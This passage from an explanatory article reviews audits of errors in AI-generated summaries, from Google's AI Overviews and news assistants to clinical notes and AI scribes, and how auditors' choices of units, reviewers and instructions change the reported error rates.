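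These objections are good reasons not to apply the 9% error rate to all Google searches. Because of errors in SimpleQA's answer key, some of the 9% marked wrong may have been right, and everyday questions may be easier. But SimpleQA asks only for single facts, so it can't measure how Google handles a question such as what to eat during cancer treatment, where an answer can be partly right and still dangerous. The objections matter less for the change between the two dates, since both rounds used the same benchmark.

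### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

Many people will have seen the claim, also from Oumi's analysis, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, but without the details. The calculation starts from the more than five trillion searches that Google processes in a year, or about 570 million an hour. The number of wrong answers depends on how many of those searches show an overview and how many of the overviews are wrong.

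| Searches that show an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 2% | 1.6 million |

The first row assumes that every search shows an overview, which is false. The 13.7% comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, for which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran tens of thousands of trending searches. It may be too low for Google as a whole, because trending searches are often just the name of a team or a celebrity, and overviews appeared for 64.7% of the searches that began with a question word. The 2% in the last row is invented, to allow for the possibility that everyday searches are much easier than SimpleQA.

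At Oumi's 9% error rate, about a fifth of all searches would have to show an overview for wrong answers to reach ten million an hour. The claim is therefore plausible, but Oumi did not measure what share of searches show an overview, and its error rate comes from questions that people rarely ask. "Millions an hour" would be safer. Both figures count every wrong answer shown, whether or not anyone read or believed it, and most wrong answers to trivia questions do no harm.

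### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues used popular searches instead of invented questions. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their program collected the trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends, entered each one into a fresh browser in the United States and saved any AI Overview that appeared. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews. The program also downloaded the pages that each overview cited.

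A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split each overview into single factual claims, about 13 on average, and compared each with the full text of all the cited pages. It gave each of the 98,020 claims one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
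| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree with each other | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

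Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported. These make up 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine. "Omitted" means that the claim does not appear in the cited pages. The study did not look for information that the summaries left out.

The rate per overview is much higher, with 58.1% of overviews containing at least one unsupported claim. If errors were independent, 13 claims with an 11% error rate would produce at least one error in 78% of overviews (1 − 0.89¹³). The observed share is lower, so the errors were clustered. In 205 overviews (2.7%), fewer than half of the claims had support.

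Two people checked the method by hand. In 100 overviews, they found that the model had extracted 24 of 1,379 claims wrongly and had missed 273 facts. They also reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. Both mistakes favoured Google, and the reviewers agreed with all 60 verdicts against an overview.

The program also could not read posts on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, so a claim that came from a video looked unsupported. More than half of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted were in overviews that cited at least one such platform. If the unread posts supported all of those claims, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Only 48% of the claims in the climate category appeared to have support, largely because the weather forecast on the cited page had changed by the time the program downloaded it.

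Half of the searches in the sample were about sports, and only 74 of the overviews were about health. Cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims in those 74, a higher share than in any other category. Xu and colleagues think that Google may apply stricter rules to subjects where mistakes can do serious harm. Advice can still be unsafe or incomplete when a cited page supports it, so the high rate of support does not rule out cases like the Guardian's.

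### Testing health answers against doctors' criteria

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested the safety of the advice more directly. In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions to Google and got an overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote separate marking criteria for each question. Each criterion either adds points for content that a good answer should have or deducts points for content that it should avoid. For example, an answer loses eight points if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. Few other studies of public summaries have anything this close to a severity scale.

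For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named at least one specific claim that would be inaccurate or potentially harmful. About 460 of these overviews (22.2%) made such a claim, which is 13% of all the overviews the researchers graded. The true share could be higher, since an overview can also contain a dangerous error that no physician anticipated.

HealthBench also has a general criterion, which is only that an answer be free of factual errors. Of the 861 overviews it applied to, 93.4% met it, but 28% of those that did still made one of the specific claims that the physicians had warned about. Graders evidently find more mistakes when they look for a named one than when they ask whether anything is wrong, so a developer who reported only the general result would have a misleadingly good score.

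Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost. They earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs that physicians expected. That score is somewhat unfair to Google, because OpenAI designed the criteria for chatbot answers, which are slightly longer. The overviews did better on emergencies, giving a suitably urgent referral for 94.9% of the 413 questions that called for one. The failures on the other 5%, about 21 overviews, may be the most worrying result in the study.

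Agnoli and colleagues also used HallOumi to check whether the cited pages supported the overviews. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements with a readable citation. When people checked 100 statements by hand, they reached a different result on 19, and in 16 of those they found support that HallOumi had missed. After correcting for these errors, the researchers estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements had support, with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. If HallOumi missed support as often in Oumi's test, the figure of 56% for correct answers without full support is probably too high as well.

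An unsupported share of 43% is much higher than the 5% that Xu and colleagues found for health, but the questions and the checking models were different. A later section looks at how such choices affect audit results. Overviews whose statements had more support did no better on the physicians' criteria, and those without any citations scored about the same as the rest. A rate of unsupported claims, whether 5% or 43%, is therefore a poor guide to how often Google gives bad health advice.

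The 22.2% figure also has weaknesses. The language model GPT-4.1 did the grading, and although it agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other, neither agreement was close to perfect. The median question had 31 words, much longer than a typical search, but the main conclusions stayed the same when the researchers analysed only the shorter questions.

### Answers about the news

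The false BBC headline came from a tool that condensed articles the BBC had chosen to send. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of AI and news, tested a different task, answering questions about current affairs. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked on the study with the BBC and other members. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and professional journalists took part in the assessment.

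According to EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. These shares add up to more than 45%, so at least 6% of the answers must have had both problems. ASIS International reports that 81% of the answers had some problem when minor issues are included. Some answers presented opinion or satire as fact.

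Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The full report by the EBU and BBC attributes most of this difference to sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant.

The assistants seem to have improved during 2025. In the BBC's first test, from February, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. ASIS International gives 37% for the later study, but this presumably covers only the part that matches the BBC's first test, since the figure for the whole study was 45%.

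These figures measure how often assistants go wrong when answering questions about the news, not when summarising a given article. To answer a question, an assistant has to find articles, decide which are current and combine them, and it can make mistakes before it summarises anything. Someone who pastes a single article into ChatGPT and asks for three sentences avoids those steps and should expect fewer errors than the 45% suggests. The study is more relevant to people who use assistants in place of a news site. The EBU cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of online news consumers, and 15% of those under 25, got news from an AI assistant.

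### Which figures measure harm?

No study described here followed readers to find out whether a summary had hurt them. The 22.2% that Agnoli and colleagues found is the closest figure to a rate of harmful summaries, because physicians decided in advance which claims would be inaccurate or dangerous. But it combines serious and minor errors, and it applies only to questions for which the physicians had named such a claim. The 5% of emergency answers without a suitably urgent referral is a narrower measure, but the harm is easier to imagine. The Guardian's cases were severe, but they don't give a rate because there is no total number of summaries to compare them with.

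The EBU's 45% figure partly reflects severity, because the journalists separated significant issues from minor ones. But much of it comes from sourcing problems, and a wrong attribution may hurt the broadcaster more than the reader.

The remaining rates measure only error. Oumi's 9% refers to wrong answers, the 11% from Xu and colleagues refers to unsupported claims, and AI Forensics' 15% refers to invented associations in texts that the auditors had made ambiguous.

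## How often do medical summaries contain errors that matter?

Some researchers now grade errors in AI summaries by the harm they could do, as hospitals have long done with mistakes in care, but most still don't. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist from 2026, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. The checklist also reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure comes from one of the most careful studies, and is low partly because it is the percentage of sentences that contain hallucinations.

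### Checking every sentence

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check 450 clinical notes. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, wrote nearly all of the notes from transcripts of consultations, most of which were mock GP appointments. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, then checked the transcript for clinically relevant sentences missing from the note. They classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

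| | Sentences checked | Sentences with an error | Error rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44% of the errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17% of the errors) |

There were nine omissions for every unsupported claim. The two error rates look fairly similar only because a transcript has almost four times as many sentences as a note. Asgari and colleagues conclude that unsupported claims are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of any single error, but 77% of all the major errors were omissions. The real gap between omissions and unsupported claims may be somewhat smaller, because a fact that the patient took three sentences to explain could count as three omissions.

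The study's 2024 preprint, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, gives examples of major and minor errors. One note recorded an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned, and another said that the patient had no other significant symptoms, although the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot. The doctors graded both errors as major. A note that added advice to rest and continue taking a painkiller contained only a minor error.

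Fabrications made up 43% of the unsupported claims. About 30% were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying type because they mostly appeared in the plan, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

All the researchers worked for TORTUS, which markets an AI documentation tool to GPs. They disclosed this in the paper but declared no competing interests. TORTUS benefits from a low error rate, but the researchers also published the counts needed to examine the 1.47% figure.

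### Combining likelihood and consequence

The label "major" does not show how bad an error's consequences could be or how likely they are, so Asgari and colleagues adapted a method from the certification of medical devices. They rated the worst consequence of each type of major error on a five-step scale, and its likelihood by the share of notes in which the error occurred. They then used a table to combine the two into a risk rating from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The bands for "high" and "low" likelihood below follow from the thresholds in the paper.

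| Share of notes with the error | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Example of the consequence* | *One patient is briefly upset* | *One patient has a lasting minor injury* | *One patient is severely injured but soon recovers* | *One patient dies* | *Several patients die* |
| Very high (over 90%) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (60–90%) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
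| Medium (10–60%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low (1–10%) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (under 1%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Unlike an average score, the table takes severity into account, but its ratings are lenient for rare, severe errors. An error that could kill one patient and occurs in fewer than 1% of notes gets a 2, the same as an error that could briefly upset one patient and occurs in half of all notes. The rating also doesn't depend on how many notes a tool writes. If a health service produced a million notes a year, an error in 0.5% of them would occur 5,000 times.

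The samples were also too small to show that an error belonged in the lowest band. The company tested each configuration on 25 notes, so a single occurrence of an error already amounts to a rate of 4%. An error that did not occur in 25 notes could still have a true rate of up to about 11%, which is in the "medium" band.

### From sentences to notes

The study's notes averaged 29 sentences, of which 0.42 were unsupported and 0.19 contained a major unsupported claim. If errors are independent, the first section's formula implies that roughly 35% of notes would have at least one unsupported claim and roughly 17% would have a major one. Counting errors per note instead of per sentence would move the study from the very bottom of the checklist's range to somewhere in the middle.

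Accounting for clustering lowers these estimates. In one of the 18 configurations, the model broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. The 25 notes from this configuration contained 54 of the 191 unsupported claims and 25 of the 84 major ones. Without them, the same calculation gives about 28% of notes with an unsupported claim and 13% with a major one. Errors may also cluster within individual notes, which would lower these percentages further.

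Major omissions were also clustered, with two configurations producing 108 of the 286. Notes averaged 0.64 major omissions each. If these occurred independently, 47% of notes would contain at least one, but omissions from the same part of a conversation probably occur together, so the true share could be much lower.

The configurations also mostly used the same 25 consultations. If one patient's story confused the model, the same mistake could appear in many of the 18 versions of that patient's note. The study's estimates are therefore much less precise than if the 450 notes had come from separate patients, and its doctors may have seen only a few distinct kinds of serious failure.

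The 450 notes also do not represent any one product. Clinicians wrote 25 of them for comparison, and another set came from a test of whether a second pass by the model could repair deliberately faulty notes. The 25 notes from the company's best configuration contained two major unsupported claims and no major omissions. If the two claims were in different notes, 8% of the notes contained a major error (95% confidence interval 1% to 26%).

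### Emergency department summaries

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) counted errors per summary for 100 visits drawn at random from about 200,000 at a San Francisco hospital. GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, each summarised the emergency doctor's note for every visit. The notes were around 800 words long, GPT-4's summaries 235 and GPT-3.5's 370. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary. They called a statement an inaccuracy if the note gave a different, correct version of it, and a hallucination if the note contained no correct version.

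| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| A hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| A clinically relevant omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The comparison is still interesting because the newer model made far fewer inaccurate statements but omitted relevant information almost as often.

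Hallucinations were most common in the plan and in the section for other events during the visit. GPT-4 often added follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged, for instance with a rheumatologist and a neurologist. Omissions were most common in the physical examination findings, where 20% of GPT-4's summaries left out something relevant, such as a cut or a heart murmur. A doctor with little time to check a summary could check these sections first, although other tools may make errors in different places.

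An experienced emergency physician then scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, and Williams and colleagues describe the potential for harm as low. But three of the roughly 120 errors scored 4 or more, which means that they could cause permanent harm:

- One summary reported vertigo, probably due to a stroke, in a patient whose diagnosis was migraine (score 6).
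- One left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke procedure (score 4).
- One left out the measured pressure inside the patient's eye (score 4).

By this count, 2% or 3% of the summaries had such an error. With only 100 summaries, the true share could plausibly be below 1% or as high as 8%. The average score of 0.57 gives almost no information about this risk, because it mostly reflects the many errors that scored 0 or 1.

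The stroke error may also be an artefact of the study. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes to protect patients' privacy, which also blanked out other words. In 15 cases, including the migraine patient's, GPT-4 filled a blank with something plausible. A tool used inside the hospital would see the complete note. Many of the invented follow-up instructions were also sensible advice that the doctor hadn't written down. Excluding these two groups of errors raises the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%.

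Errors can also concentrate in the most important details. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) tested summaries of reports on a procedure that removes clots from the brain's arteries after a stroke. The models had hallucination rates of 23–25%. Of the hallucinations, 45% concerned which side the blocked vessel was on and 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened.

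### Chart summaries in a hospital record system

Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, has built in a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes for a doctor who is about to see the patient. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians in San Diego to try the tool on recent patient records before the hospital introduced it. The physicians rated 208 summaries and commented on 147 of them. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme, and a comment could fall under more than one.

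| Theme | Comments |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant summary | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, mainly on the amount of text | 27 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Hallucination or other wrong information | 5 |
| Bias | 1 |

Complaints about missing information were nine times as common as complaints about wrong information. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the source notes. The comment on bias was also about an omission. The summary did not mention a severe premenstrual disorder for which the patient's medication had recently changed.

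The most serious of the five wrong statements confused severe with moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to the physician's comment, the cardiologist wrote "severe" and the tool wrote "moderate". Kahl and colleagues' discussion can be read as describing the opposite swap, but the comment is more direct evidence. Understating the condition would also be more dangerous than overstating it, because severe stenosis can require a new valve and a doctor who reads "moderate" may decide to wait.

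The physicians wrote down what they noticed and did not check each summary systematically against the record, so these counts are not error rates. Omissions are particularly easy to overlook, as Kahl and colleagues point out, so the true number was probably higher than 46. The simple ratings were even less informative. The physicians rated 64% of the summaries as positive, including some they criticised in their comments.

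The physicians tested the tool in 2024, although the paper appeared in 2026, and the tool ran on the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023. That model could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output, so the tool sometimes summarised just two notes from a long record. Current models accept far more text, which should remove that cause of omissions. A higher limit would not have helped the transplant patient, because the tool already had the relevant note.

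### Do doctors make fewer serious errors?

Doctors' notes contain errors too, so a tool that makes mistakes could still be an improvement. Asgari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moramarco and others, which found about one error and four omissions in the average note written by a person. The 450 model-written notes in their own study averaged 0.42 unsupported claims and 3.8 omissions, but annotators in the two studies may have applied different standards. The 25 notes that clinicians wrote for Asgari and colleagues' study are a fairer comparison, because the same rules applied to them. They had slightly more unsupported claims than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

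*Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (2023) also found that fabrications were more common in human summaries of medical research (28%) than in those by models, although the researchers urge caution about that figure.

Three later studies had reviewers judge AI and human versions of documents about the same patients.

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared AI-written notes with the ones emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to a hospital ward. They trained Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on the hospital's own notes and combined it with fixed rules for copying items such as test results. Three emergency physicians rated both versions for 50 patients and judged what could happen if nobody corrected the AI note. Hartman works for a company that develops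 such software.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested another Epic tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at a Dutch hospital. Two clinicians rated each of 292 pairs of summaries, each with an unedited AI version and a physician-written one, without knowing which was which. They also said whether they would trust the summaries in routine care.

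*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward Round Records* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, both from late 2025. The models used earlier notes on 256 poisoning patients in China to write the record of a senior doctor's first ward round. Three emergency physicians compared the results with the real records without knowing who or what had written them, using the same 0 to 7 harm scale as Williams and colleagues. The task goes beyond summarising, because the record also needs a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a prognosis.

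| Study and model | Average score, AI and doctors | Measure of serious problems | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman and colleagues, Llama 2 | 4.04 and 4.36 out of 5 (usefulness) | Safety ratings of 2 out of 5 | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Mehri and colleagues, GPT-4o | 14 and 14 out of 15 (median) | Summaries that at least one reviewer did not trust | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | 23.3 and 23.9 out of 25 | Records with potential for permanent harm or worse | 2.0% | 0.8% |
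| Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek | 24.1 and 23.9 out of 25 | Records with potential for permanent harm or worse | 3.1% | 0.8% |

In every row, the average scores are close but the AI documents have at least twice as many serious problems. DeepSeek's records scored higher than the doctors' on average, largely because they discussed alternative diagnoses and the prognosis more thoroughly, yet DeepSeek also produced the most high-harm records.

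The 7.3% in the handoff study is 11 low ratings out of 150. Three physicians each rated all 50 AI notes, so the low ratings could refer to as few as four notes or as many as 11. No physician gave a 1, the rating for a threat to life. The low ratings were mostly for missing information and faulty reasoning, while the few hallucinations posed little or no risk. Automated measures, by contrast, favoured the AI notes. On a measure of consistency with the source, the AI notes scored 0.69 and the doctors' notes 0.46. Hartman and colleagues explain that doctors write tersely, use jargon and add knowledge that is not in the record, all of which such measures penalise.

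Mehri and colleagues found that the AI summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers judged that they could not safely rely on nine of the AI summaries (3.1%) in practice. This is a looser measure than harm, since a reviewer may distrust a summary that would hurt nobody. The hospital now requires its doctors to review and edit the AI drafts, so these results describe the summaries before that check.

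The high-harm figures from the poisoning study need more caution. They represent eight records for DeepSeek, five for GPT-5.1 and two for the doctors. Zhu and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant and that the difference in average harm scores (0.82, 0.71 and 0.45) is not. Recalculating both tests from the published figures gives the opposite result. Differences at least as large as those in the record counts would arise by chance about 16% of the time, while differences as large as those in average harm would very rarely arise by chance.

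The 2.0% and 3.1% are also close to the 2% or 3% of GPT-4's emergency summaries that contained an error this severe. The tasks differ too much for this to show that models have not improved since GPT-4, but the similarity is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

The same study's error counts are more reliable because they are larger. GPT-5.1 made 2.3 errors per record, DeepSeek 2.6 and the doctors 1.4. Most of the difference came from omissions, which the models made more than twice as often as the doctors. Both models left out changes in vital signs and important findings from abdominal examinations. The doctors fabricated things about as often as the models did. Some recorded blood-pressure drugs that the patient never received, and one copying error changed fluid around the lungs to fluid around the heart.

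## Why do audits of the same kind of tool report different rates?

Two audits of Google's health summaries, described earlier, found rates of unsupported claims of about 5% and 43%, and rates in studies of clinical notes vary just as widely. Different tools, inputs and units explain some of this variation. Auditors must also decide what counts as an error, and Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much that decision alone can change a rate.

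### An audit of three AI scribes

Fox and colleagues gave the same 142 consultations to three commercial AI scribes, which they call A, B and C. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians spoke to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. Scribes B and C listened to recordings. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for each, in different formats. This produced 565 notes, which the researchers checked in three steps:

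1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. They produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate, and the 5,898 that it rated high or medium went on to the next step.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute the candidate if they could defensibly do so. An error counted if both models upheld it. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

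Only 618 candidates were confirmed. They came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several searches often found the same error, and the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. These duplicates don't affect the 31.3% figure, because each note counts once however many errors it contains.

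The table shows the five largest groups of findings.

| Failure | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | The patient takes ibuprofen for cramps, and the note lists nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | The name is inaudible, and the note calls the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
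| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, and the note gives only the advice |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific date |
| Invented examinations | 42 | 13 | 10 | The note of a telephone call describes a physical examination |

All the missing diagnoses in this table came from Scribe A, in both of its formats. One of the most dangerous errors was an invented aspirin allergy, which Scribe B recorded after a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

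One failure fitted none of the categories the researchers had taken from earlier studies of scribes. A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B also recorded the abandoned splint as treatment given. A checker that only looked for a matching passage in the transcript would miss this error, because the doctor had mentioned the splint. All 11 findings of this kind came from that one consultation and probably represent two distinct errors, so they don't show how often scribes do this.

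The scribes had no access to patient records, although many hospitals would connect a scribe to the record system and fill in the patient's name and sex automatically. Not counting the invented identities and dates as errors lowers the share of faulty notes from 31.3% to 24.8%. The lower figure is only a rough estimate for a connected scribe, because access to records might not prevent all of those errors and could prevent others.

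The overall rate also depends on the mix of notes. The rate was 43.4% for notes from the British recordings, 28.3% for the American ones and about 17% for the consultations that the researchers wrote. Scribe A produced half the notes and had the lowest rate, 21.3%, compared with 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Giving each scribe equal weight would raise the overall rate to about 35%.

### Changing one instruction

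The models in the third step worked under a sceptical instruction to reject a candidate if the note's wording was a paraphrase, a normal convention or a justified inference, if the error was clinically immaterial, or if they were uncertain. To test the effect of this instruction, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes again under a sign-off instruction. This was to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. They kept the model, evidence and settings the same.

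| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, sceptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, sceptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreak, sceptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, sign-off | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction multiplied the number of confirmed errors by more than eight. Claude Opus 5 upheld 902 candidate errors that it had previously rejected, and still upheld all those it had upheld before. Almost every note failed, partly because the thorough search had produced about 11 candidates per note, and a note passed only if the reviewer rejected all of them. The share of faulty notes therefore depends on how many possible errors the auditors find as well as on how they judge them.

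The choice of model also affected the failure rate. Under the same sceptical instruction, GPT-5.5 failed twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. A panel combining the two models with a tiebreak failed the same share of notes as Claude Opus 5 alone. An audit using only GPT-5.5 could have reported that one note in two failed.

The instruction also changed how the products compared. The share of candidates upheld for the worst scribe was 4.5 times that for the best under the sceptical instruction, but only 1.2 times under the sign-off instruction, where B replaced C as the worst. B and C also swap places in the main audit when the invented identities and dates are left out, although the differences between them are too small to be reliable.

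Neither end of the range is the true error rate. The 96.5% includes many harmless faults, such as text under the wrong heading. The reviewers upheld 4.3% of those candidates under the sceptical instruction and 88.5% under the other instruction. The 27.8% is closer to a rate of harmful notes because the sceptical instruction excludes immaterial errors, but it also excludes errors on which the models' judgements were uncertain.

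Differences of this kind may also explain part of the gap between the 5% and 43% for Google's health summaries.

### Asking clinicians

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. A physician co-author accepted 20 of 21 errors the panel had upheld (95% confidence interval 77% to 99%). An independent clinician accepted all 12 in a separate sample (76% to 100%). This suggests that most of the 618 findings are real, but the clinicians checked only 33 of them.

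The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected. The clinicians thought all 13 were real errors and graded 11 as critical, meaning they could plausibly affect the patient's treatment or safety. The panel rejected 1,697 such candidates in total. If even half were real, the number of findings would more than double, although many would be in notes that had already failed.

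The clinicians may also have been too ready to agree. They accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and the samples contained no deliberately false errors to test whether they would reject one. In another check, the physician author looked at ten omissions that the panel had rejected. He thought eight of the rejections were fair and gave no verdict on the other two. For most of these he saw only part of the note, so this is weak evidence in the panel's favour. On balance, 31.3% is more likely to be too low than too high for these notes, but we can't tell by how much from the clinicians' checks.

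Clinicians looking for errors unaided can report a very different rate from an automated reviewer. Fox and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint by Bergman and others, all affiliated with the vendor of the AI scribe they tested, covering 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the automated reviewer flagged many things that were not errors, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

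Using more clinicians would not necessarily settle it either. In another preprint by Bergman and others, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An audit that uses one clinician as its standard therefore partly measures that clinician's opinions.

### When an inference counts as an error

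A clinical note is supposed to contain some interpretation. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work at the clinical documentation software company Augnito, argue that many audits count this interpretation as an error. A language model wrote notes from 100 consultation transcripts, and two versions of an automated judge checked each claim. The first counted a claim as a hallucination if nobody had stated it directly, which gave an average rate of 35.2%. The second accepted paraphrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

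The first judge was often wrong. In one consultation, the patient took Zestril and the note listed lisinopril, which is the same drug. The judge flagged the name because "lisinopril" did not appear in the transcript.

Other cases are harder to judge. The same patient had a burning pain in his stomach and had taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stopped the ibuprofen and ordered a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never named a diagnosis. The note listed "peptic ulcer disease". The second judge accepted this, and many doctors would too, although it presents a suspicion as a conclusion. The judge also accepted a suggestion in the note to consider referring the patient to a specialist if the symptoms persisted. Guidelines recommend this, but the doctor had not mentioned it, and a colleague who read the note would think that he had. Williams and colleagues counted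 similar additions to emergency summaries as hallucinations.

The second judge's average is close to that of the human annotators, but the judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims. Vachhani and colleagues give two examples of fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither is in the note they print for that consultation. The printed note does give the patient a "15 pack-year history", which their examples leave out. He said he had smoked for about fifteen years, so the figure is correct only if he smoked a pack a day.

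The two versions differed in more than their instructions. The second could look up medical terms in a reference database and search the whole consultation for support, while the first checked each section of the note separately. The experiment by Fox and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of instructions because they changed only the instructions.

The two papers use "strict" in opposite senses. Vachhani's team calls a judge strict for holding the note to a high standard, which results in many reported errors. Fox's team uses the word for a reviewer who demands strong evidence that something is an error and therefore reports few. A vendor that advertises a low error rate "under strict review" could mean either.

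### Omissions and severity

Audits also disagree about which errors are most common. Fox and colleagues classed 23.1% of their findings as omissions, but cite earlier audits by Biro, Anderson, Kernberg and others in which the share was between 54% and 86%. The lower share does not necessarily mean that the scribes in the new audit left out less, because the panel upheld only 6.1% of candidate omissions, compared with 32.2% of candidate dose or measurement errors and 24.6% of candidate inventions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and the models were instructed to reject anything uncertain. If they had upheld omissions as often as inventions, omissions would have been the largest group.

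The panel also did not count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note. This rule explained ten of a sample of 40 rejected omissions. Some other audits count a fact as missing if it is not in the section where it belongs. A doctor who checks only the allergy section before prescribing would probably prefer that rule.

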